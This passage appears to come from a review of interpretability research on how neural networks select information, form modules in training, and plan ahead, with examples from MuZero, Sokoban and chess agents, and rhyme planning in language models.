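In a stricter test, putting the country's components, now along up to 35 directions, into a run with a grey image recovered about 85% of the right answers. But these components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, because the model could usually still answer from the real flag without them. The model probably has other ways to reach the answer. The experiments don't identify which heads or other parts carry the selected information.

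To see how selection develops, Huang and Wang joined an existing vision encoder and language model and trained only the connector between them. In their example with a cup and a book, both names became readable early in training, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question was about. The correct object ranked higher for each question only later in training. The language model's attention heads kept the same weights throughout, so the improvement must have come from how the connector presented the image to them. This is only one image, but it suggests that selection can depend as much on the format of the information as on the heads that read it.

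### Representing one's own selection

A system can select information without recording what it selected. In a standard transformer, an attention head writes a weighted mixture of information from different positions into the residual stream, but not the attention weights it used. Later layers can't read those attention weights directly, but they could infer them from the copied content, or training could make a head copy information about position as well. So the architecture provides selection, but the model has to learn any representation of that selection.

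The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory makes this distinction central to its account of consciousness. People have a body schema, a model of where their limbs are that leaves out most detail about muscles and joints. Graziano proposes that the brain has a similarly simplified model of its own attention, which it uses to predict and control what it attends to. He also proposes that conscious experience depends on the contents of this model.

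In 2021, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano used a small artificial agent with a movable window of attention to test whether such a model is useful. The agent learned to keep the window on a moving target when its input included a map of the window's position, and did badly without the map. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments in which agents cooperate better when they receive a visual signal of their own and other agents' attention. In these experiments, the designers supply the information about attention and the agents learn to use it, so the results are evidence that an attention schema is useful, but not that ordinary training produces one.

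Normandale and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Vickram Premakumar and colleagues as support for attention schemas. Its networks had to predict their own internal activations as an extra task, and they became simpler and easier to predict. This is a form of self-modelling, but the networks did not specifically model attention.

The evidence for language models is more tentative. Normandale and colleagues cite recent findings that the largest models can monitor and shift their attention during a task. Dehaene and Naccache also think that flexible routing requires a system to model its own capacities, and they see early signs of self-monitoring in J-space. In one example, the word "damn" appeared in the lens after Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed. This suggests that the model registered its failure, but it could do so without representing where its attention heads were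 reading from.

Normandale and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would look for an internal variable that seems to represent what the model is attending to, change it, and check how the model's priorities and reports respond. With the cup and the book, switching the variable from one object to the other should make the model process the second object more fully and report attending to it. If only the report changed, the variable would affect how the model describes its attention without controlling that attention. If only the processing changed, the variable might be part of the selection mechanism, and the model's reports would have some other source.

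## Modules built in and modules that form in training

Psychologists often divide the mind into modules, such as one for recognising faces and another for understanding speech. Engineers use the same word for separate blocks in a network's design. It can refer to any of these properties:

- Structural modularity concerns wiring. The units form groups, with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups.
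- Functional specialisation concerns what the groups do. A specialised group does one kind of job and contributes little to others.
- Encapsulation concerns access to information. Jerry Fodor argued that some parts of the mind can't draw on most of what a person knows. On his view, this is why measuring the lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make them look equal.

A network can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a network receives two numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, and its units fall into two groups, L and R.

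| Property | Wiring | Jobs | What L receives from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity only | dense inside each group, a few connections between them | both groups help with sums and products | intermediate results that L needs |
| Specialisation only | every unit connects to every other | L adds and R multiplies | R's results, which can change L's answer |
| Encapsulation of L only | L sends to every unit in R | both groups help with sums and products | nothing |

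Designers can guarantee structural modularity and encapsulation by leaving out connections. Training can also encapsulate a group of units that has incoming connections, by setting the weights so that those inputs don't affect it. Specialisation usually depends on the weights. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a similar contrast in 2024 between architectural modularity, which designers build in, and emergent modularity, which develops during training.

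*Allocating structure to function* quotes Barrett and Kurzban, who identify modules by their functional specialisation and well-defined inputs and don't require encapsulation. So two people who define modules differently can agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it has modules.

The usual test for specialisation is a double dissociation. If removing group L ruins addition but spares multiplication, and removing group R does the reverse, the two groups have different functions. The result for R alone wouldn't show this, because multiplication might be harder, so that any damage would hurt it more.

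A psychological theory holds that people repeat familiar words by one route and made-up words by another. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) trained a network to repeat both kinds and then removed its hidden units one at a time. Every removal impaired the repetition of made-up words more than that of familiar words, so there was no evidence of two routes in the network.

### Separate parts don't have to specialise

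In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether separately wired groups of units learn separate functions. Their network had two groups of 100 units, and each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and the right choice depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each group therefore only needed information from the other about whether its digit was odd.

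Béna and Goodman scored the wiring with a standard measure of structural modularity, which for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where p is the share of possible connections between the groups that actually exist. Q is 0 when they all exist and 0.5 when none do. At Q = 0.35, the network lacked 82% of these connections, yet its groups showed little or no specialisation. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the connections remained.

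*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used smaller groups and varied more of the conditions. The groups specialised more when units or connections were scarce. They specialised less when the two digits tended to match, since recognising one then reveals a lot about the other. When both groups saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. The amount of specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. These are toy networks, but they show that we can't infer that groups do separate jobs just because they are wired separately.

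A modular design also has to earn its keep. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial problems that mix between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, the network receives two numbers and the name of a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum, such as 2x + y or x − 3y. The modular networks had one module per rule and combined the modules' answers:

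output = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_R·y_R

Here y₁ is the first module's answer and p₁ is the share it gets. In one design, Mittal and colleagues set the shares by hand so that each module handled exactly one rule. It usually did best, especially with many rules. When the division of labour was learned in training, modular networks generally beat ordinary ones, but often only slightly. Some modules did almost nothing while others covered several rules, and this problem grew with the number of rules.

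The modular network could have produced the ideal division with the right weights, but training didn't find them. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training for each design, so better training methods might narrow the gap.

A trained network can also fail to use a part that its designers supplied for a particular purpose. In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) built a small network that works out the result of several shuffles of five items and decides how long to keep computing. Some questions were worth eight times as much as others. A value module predicted which ones almost perfectly and fed its prediction into the stopping mechanism. After training, the amount of computation was still unrelated to the stakes (correlation −0.01). A hand-written rule that weighed the predicted stakes against the chance of success raised the payoff by 0.151, on a scale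 from 0 to 1, over a rule based only on difficulty. The stakes in this task were unrelated to the content of the questions, and the result might differ where they are related.

### What the experts in a language model do

Mixture-of-experts models are the most common language models with built-in modules. Their routers send each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether these experts develop specialties like biology or law, as the name suggests.

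Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in much narrower tasks. One expert in the model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. To find such roles, they gave a language model 20 passages on which an expert had a large effect and asked it for a one-sentence description. They then tested whether a second model could use the description to pick out other passages that activated the expert, and it usually did well.

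Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to fit the descriptions of 30 experts. The matching expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. In 80% of cases, the router didn't send that expert prompts written for other experts at all. But they measured contributions without removing any experts, so we don't know how much the model depends on these experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted multiple-choice questions into nine subject areas and recorded the routing in three models. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received much of the routing weight whatever the subject, and in one layer it received 70.5%. Switching off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy from 39% to 12% or less in the three cases they highlight.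 They didn't switch off other experts for comparison, so part of the drop may come from disrupting the layer rather than from losing those particular experts.

They also recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end alike, so the routing may look more uniform there than it is over a whole text.

The most convincing account of the disagreement comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They looked inside the experts of six models and scored each neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream:

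contribution = routing weight × activation × length of the neuron's output vector

One study selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random selection. Between 13% and 23% of experts held most of the neurons specific to one kind of text, but these experts also held neurons for other kinds. The router favoured experts with many of the relevant neurons. A study that looks only at whole experts can therefore find or miss a preference for a subject, depending on how it measures preference.

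The prompt's format also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons, which is another reason to doubt that the routing can be read from one position in one kind of prompt.

How far experts specialise also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model were used more for one language, Hebrew or English, than for the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The boundaries that designers drew around the experts only partly match the divisions that training produced.

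### Specialisation without built-in boundaries

Networks built without separate blocks can also divide their work. To find such divisions, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty for every weight kept shrinks the mask towards the smallest set of weights that can still do a chosen task. They can then invert the mask to delete exactly those weights and see what else fails.

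One of their networks, an LSTM, had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum:

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, even though the network had learned addition in both sets of weights. A double dissociation can show that two sets of weights serve different tasks, but they may still perform the same computation.

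Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply through shared input and output units. The two operations shared more weights in the outer layers than in the middle layers. Across these experiments, weight sharing depended more on where numbers entered and left the network than on how similar the operations were.

Experiments with masks need a control, because a mask can isolate a capable subnetwork even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman used a similar method and checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

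Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, also used random weights as a baseline. They studied T5, a transformer without experts, and grouped related units in its MLPs without changing what the network computes. They looked for units whose activations separated true facts from false ones. In the trained network, 21.4% of the groups held significantly more of these units than expected by chance, compared with 6.1% of random groups in the same network and 0.1% of random groups in an untrained one. So training produced the specialised units, and they tended to cluster.

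When Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for their role in several language tasks, the model did little better than guessing on those tasks. They didn't report whether the noise also impaired factual recall, so the result shows that the tasks depend on these groups, but not that the groups are used only for those tasks.

They also found that what each group was good at had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, while individual units took about 75%. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in mixture-of-experts models, where the ranking of neurons kept changing during pretraining after the ranking of experts looked stable.

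### Language and reasoning in large models

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while a person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this comparison to 18 language models. The team selected the units whose responses to the two kinds of text differed most, and ablating these units impaired the models' performance on language tasks. According to EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works, similar comparisons found units for reasoning or social thinking in some models but not in others.

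Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that this identifies a language network. Setting an activation to zero can put the rest of the model into a state it never normally enters. A few units with unusually large activations could stand out in the comparison, and setting them to zero could do great damage, whatever their function.

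Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a gentler method and tested for selectivity directly. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every MLP neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

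where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Han and colleagues then gave one task's neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative version, and tested the model on the other tasks:

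| Domain the neurons came from | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains, and all six models showed much the same pattern. The models are ordinary transformers with no such division in their design, so what Han and colleagues call a "modular architecture" is learned computation. The researchers suggest that it develops because separate neurons keep skills from interfering with each other during both processing and learning. The brain's need to save energy can't explain modularity in these models, because nothing in training penalises them for using more neurons.

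GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, served as a baseline. It showed a division between language and everything else but not between the kinds of reasoning, which makes it less likely that the groups reflect only differences in vocabulary. But GPT-2 is also much smaller than the six models, so a copy of one of them with its weights randomized would be a better comparison.

The scoring method also favours neurons that track the detail that changes between versions of a problem, and misses those that every version needs equally. A neuron that responds equally to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model can't add without it. This may be why ablating the language neurons hardly affected reasoning problems posed in words. Those neurons came mostly from tests of grammar, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and reading a question probably takes much more than that.

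### From a needed part to a module

A part that a model needs for a task is the module for that task only if it does little else. A language model needs its embedding to do arithmetic, but the embedding is not an arithmetic module, because the model needs it for its other tasks too. Researchers often overlook this condition and call a part the module for a task after showing only that the model needs it.

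Shared parts are common in trained models. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found a core of weights whose removal disrupted every language. Removing the weights specific to one language did less harm, and the harm was more selective. Someone who tested the core on French alone could have mistaken it for a French module. Specialisation may also follow a broader category than the one a researcher has in mind. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for the units behind 67 grammatical patterns in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement use the same units.

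Comparing the damage from removing chosen units with the damage from removing random ones doesn't show whether the chosen units serve only one function. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating "key" neurons in Llama-3 changed the part-of-speech labels of 46.3% of verbs, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. The key neurons clearly matter for verbs, but they might matter for many other things too.

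The choice of measure can also decide which module a researcher finds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tried to damage Chinese and English separately in 17 models. Removing the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model. The corresponding effect for English was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them. The asymmetry reversed when importance was measured another way.

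Backup parts cause the opposite mistake. If two groups can both do a sum, removing either one does no harm, and a researcher might conclude that neither of them adds. When Wang and Reid removed a concept from one loop of the looped model Ouro, later loops restored it. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version in Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts. They barred the model from using the experts that specialised in a task, then trained it further on that task. It still averaged 72.8, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model, probably because other experts took over. Removing suspected backups together would help to reveal them. Hanna and colleagues prefer to look for whole circuits, which should be both necessary and sufficient for a task.

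Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show whether a group is encapsulated. L might do all the adding and none of the multiplying and still change its answer in response to something R sends. In a standard transformer, every MLP reads the shared residual stream, so the architecture doesn't keep information out of any group. Training might still produce encapsulation. To test for it, a researcher could change information outside a group's usual subject, for example by altering the model's representation of a speaker's feelings, and check whether its grammar neurons respond differently.

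*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, notes that language models have no obviously separable input processors, and it doesn't claim to have found encapsulated processors in Claude. Results like those of Han and colleagues can support claims that need only specialised groups, but no positive result yet supports claims that need modules in Fodor's sense, including the claim that a model has a full global workspace.

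## Planning with and without a built-in planner

A planner is one of the few specialised parts that engineers regularly build into AI systems. Other systems have no such part, yet researchers report that some of them plan. The reports are hard to compare because researchers use the word "planning" for different things. On a fairly demanding definition, a system plans if:

1. it represents possible future actions, or the states they would lead to;
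2. it compares or evaluates these possibilities;
3. the result causes its present choice.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set nearly the same conditions but add that the evaluation must be based on predicted consequences.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where the left path is shorter but ends at a locked door, and it turns right. If it represented both paths, predicted that the left one would fail and turned right for that reason, it planned. If it turned right only because training had rewarded that at similar-looking forks, it acted out of habit. Researchers could often distinguish the two by moving the locked door to the right path, but a large enough set of habits could cover that case too, so they also have to examine the robot's internal computation.

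A system may also compute something early that only helps later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the early representation doesn't affect that choice.

### MuZero's built-in search

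MuZero is a game-playing system from DeepMind that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched through future moves using the exact rules of the game. MuZero searches too, but it has to learn its own model of what moves lead to. The model consists of three learned functions:

s = h(observation)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

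The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state s, a list of numbers. The second predicts the reward r and the next hidden state s′ after an action a. The third estimates how promising each action looks from a hidden state (p) and how much reward to expect from that state onwards (v).

Ordinary software uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures:

1. Starting from the present state, it follows a branch of the tree. It favours actions that have led to high values so far, and actions that p recommends but the search has rarely tried.
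2. When it reaches an untried action, it uses g and f to add a new state to the tree.
3. It passes the new estimate back along the branch and updates the average value of each action on the way.

After many rounds of search, MuZero picks its move according to how often the search chose each one. Later rewards count for slightly less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, taking a coin worth 1 and ending in a state worth 0.2 has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18. Skipping the coin to reach a state worth 2 has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the search comes to favour skipping it.

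MuZero meets the first and third conditions by design, because with any weights it builds a tree of future actions and uses the tree to choose one. The second condition also depends on training, because the software always compares values, but only training makes those values predictions about the game. With random weights, MuZero would compare futures unrelated to the current board position.

MuZero's model is trained to predict only future rewards, values and the policy p, not what the board will look like. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which MuZero was also trained to predict its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the system behaved in much the same way.

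According to the same paper, MuZero uses search both to select actions during play and to produce the targets from which p learns. After training, p therefore contains some of what earlier searches found, and a good move may owe more to p than to the search that has just run. This means we can't infer from MuZero's strength at a game how much it relies on planning during play. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the search during play while keeping the trained weights fixed.

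*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) concludes that MuZero's learned model gives "rather limited" support for finding better ways to play. One likely reason is that MuZero trains mostly on the kinds of moves it already makes, while finding a better plan requires predicting the results of unfamiliar ones. The paper speculates that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. A built-in planner guarantees that a system searches, but the quality of its plans depends on what it has learned.

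### A Sokoban agent without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied a version with an 8 × 8 board, four boxes and four targets.

Their agent uses DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through the layers three times before each move. The design contains no search procedure or explicit model of the game, but DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban and do better when given extra time before moving. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of habits might produce the same behaviour.

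Bush and colleagues first looked for representations of future actions. For each square, they defined two facts about the rest of the game: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". They then trained probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers for that square. These probes were far more accurate than probes that received the raw board. Each had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that also received the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares were hardly more accurate, which suggests that the agent stores each piece of information at the square it concerns.

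Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings for a whole board as arrows. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The routes grew over successive passes through the layers, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, an efficient method that works from both ends of a problem.

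The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is partly that the plans change. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that wouldn't work and then switched to a longer one. In others, the agent reassigned a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the probes predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the first condition, because the revisions are selected examples and the researchers didn't isolate a quantity inside the agent that scores one route against another.

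To test the third condition, they edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for stepping or pushing that way. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. They compared the probe's directions with random ones of similar size:

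| Whose route the edit changed | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's | from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| the agent's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| a box's | from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| a box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits also often worked, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. But the probe's directions worked much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's internal plan and its behaviour both switched to the long route.

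The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from time to think. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Copies in which the probes could read the plans more accurately also solved more additional levels when given time to think.

The evidence therefore supports all three conditions in this agent, though less directly for evaluation. The recurrent design makes this kind of search easier to learn because it provides a memory laid out like the board and makes repeated passes over it. Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet design, an ordinary stack of layers.

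### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a built-in tree search. Researchers can also run the network by itself, giving it a board position and getting back a probability for every legal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Without the tree search, any look-ahead has to happen in one pass through those layers.

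*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested this with tactical puzzles, where the best move is hard to find without considering what follows. For example, a player might give up a piece on the first move because the opponent's reply allows checkmate on the third. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activations with those from an altered version of the position, one square and one layer at a time.

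Patching most squares made little difference, but patching the square where the third move would land had an effect comparable to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found attention heads that carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.

So on these puzzles the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which meets the first and third conditions. Patching the squares of the best line can't by itself show that the network compared that line with others, because it might have recognised a familiar pattern and marked the squares involved. The researchers also chose puzzles on which the network was especially likely to look ahead, so the result doesn't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

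A later test suggests that the network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move gains support partway through the layers and then loses it. The paper attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If so, the third condition holds for some positions and fails for others in the same network with the same weights.

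### Preparing for later words

A language model can write down a plan and then follow it. It is harder to tell whether it also plans in its activations before any of the plan appears in the text. Training scores each prediction separately, but it can still reward preparing for later ones, because attention lets later positions use activations from earlier positions. When a later prediction is wrong, backpropagation also adjusts how the network computes those earlier activations.

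*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which early activations can become useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something it doesn't need yet because it will probably need it later. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, researchers trained "myopic" models, in which a later error could not change the computation at earlier positions. These models can still use breadcrumbs, but their training doesn't reward pre-caching.

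The first experiment used an artificial task in which the network reads a series of random numbers. Usually it has to repeat the current number, but sometimes it must compute sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. With the sum required 30% of the time, the ordinary transformer had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A transformer can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

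On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. The gap between normal and myopic training was larger in bigger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The task a model is trained on matters as well as its size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the first output token contains about later tokens. This information faded quickly with distance in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths.

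Neither result meets all three conditions for planning. A network that stores a sine for later hasn't considered any options, and information about future tokens may not affect the next token.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because the second line has to end in a rhyme, and a writer who picks the rhyming word early can lead up to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

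The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. "Like a starving" makes sense before "rabbit" but not before "habit", so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers also injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a similar example using the J-lens. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the Claude model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so this single example shows that a representation of a future word can affect an earlier choice.

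The two Claude studies support the first and third conditions. "Rabbit" and "habit" are two possible endings, and removing one leads the model to use the other. But the experiments don't show why the model ended the line with "rabbit". It may have judged which word would make a better line, or "rabbit" may simply have been more strongly associated with carrots.

### Where other models keep the rhyme

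Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the activation at the end of a new first line. At the right layer and position, this usually made the model end the second line in the other sound.

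Maar and colleagues then tested whether the rest of the second line had led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to supply a last word. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

That conclusion depends on which activation the edit changed. In most of the models, the edit worked well only at the last word of the first line. Making the activation for "pain" resemble that of a word like "sick" is much like changing the prompt, so a model that retrieves the rhyme sound only when it produces the rhyming word would respond the same way. An effect at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

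In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the difference more closely in 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the next position. But when they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, the ending changed to match in 67% of trials with Gemma 3 27B and in no more than 7% with any other model. Replacing the activations at the last word changed the ending to match in 76% of trials with Qwen3 32B and 75% with Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models have information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently don't use it there.

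In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of trials, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best single layer. All these models are transformers, so the basic design doesn't explain why only Gemma 3 27B does this. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is in the details of its architecture or in its training.

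Even in Gemma, the line break may hold only the sound that the next line has to match, rather than a chosen word. Whether this counts as a plan depends on how it affects the words before the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. These heads made a significant difference only at certain words, usually near the end. In one couplet, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Patching just these two heads recovered 89% of the effect on the model's preference between the two endings.

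Hanna and Ameisen found even less advance preparation in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, features that track the model's place in the poem cause it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In the larger models, editing this sound changed the final rhyme in about 40% of couplets. But the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words had.

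The two studies partly disagree about Qwen, since Maar and colleagues did find that its lines lead up to the rhyme. Their tests differ, and short phrases may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in Qwen3 14B that prepare for a particular word, such as "night" just before the model writes "in the night". A line ending in such a phrase would pass the test with the missing word, even though the model had planned only a few words ahead.

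### Planning or improvising

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking just one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" before it can correctly write "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely in models that got it right, and making those features five times as strong made "an" much more likely where a model got it wrong.

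To test whether the feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, as a fixed association between words, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features constant. The effect on "an" shrank, so much of it must pass through other features, including ones that promote an article. This supports the third condition for a very short plan, but it doesn't show that the model compared one noun with another.

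Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two requirements for a planning feature. First, it must promote a particular future token. Second, suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the future token, and remove the future token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the future token appears, they count the model as improvising.

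By this test, Gemma 2 2B improvised on the carrot poem. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The researchers also tried 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They were able to classify 24, and the model planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11. In one task, it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed it, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the digits and failed the task.

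They then gave the same tasks to the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often planned too, but towards a bad target. On a task about a mathematical formula, it had features for two future tokens, "2" and "-", and wrote the wrong formula. When they suppressed "-", it wrote the right one. The model evidently represented two options, but the experiment doesn't show that it compared what each would lead to. The later training seems to have improved the choice of target without creating the ability to plan towards one.

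Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the strongest current ones, and several of the abilities grew with size, so failures at 2 or 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about larger models.

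### The objection that these are narrow heuristics

Someone might accept all these results and still say the networks have learned a collection of tricks: tracing routes in Sokoban, spotting patterns in chess and associating words in poems.

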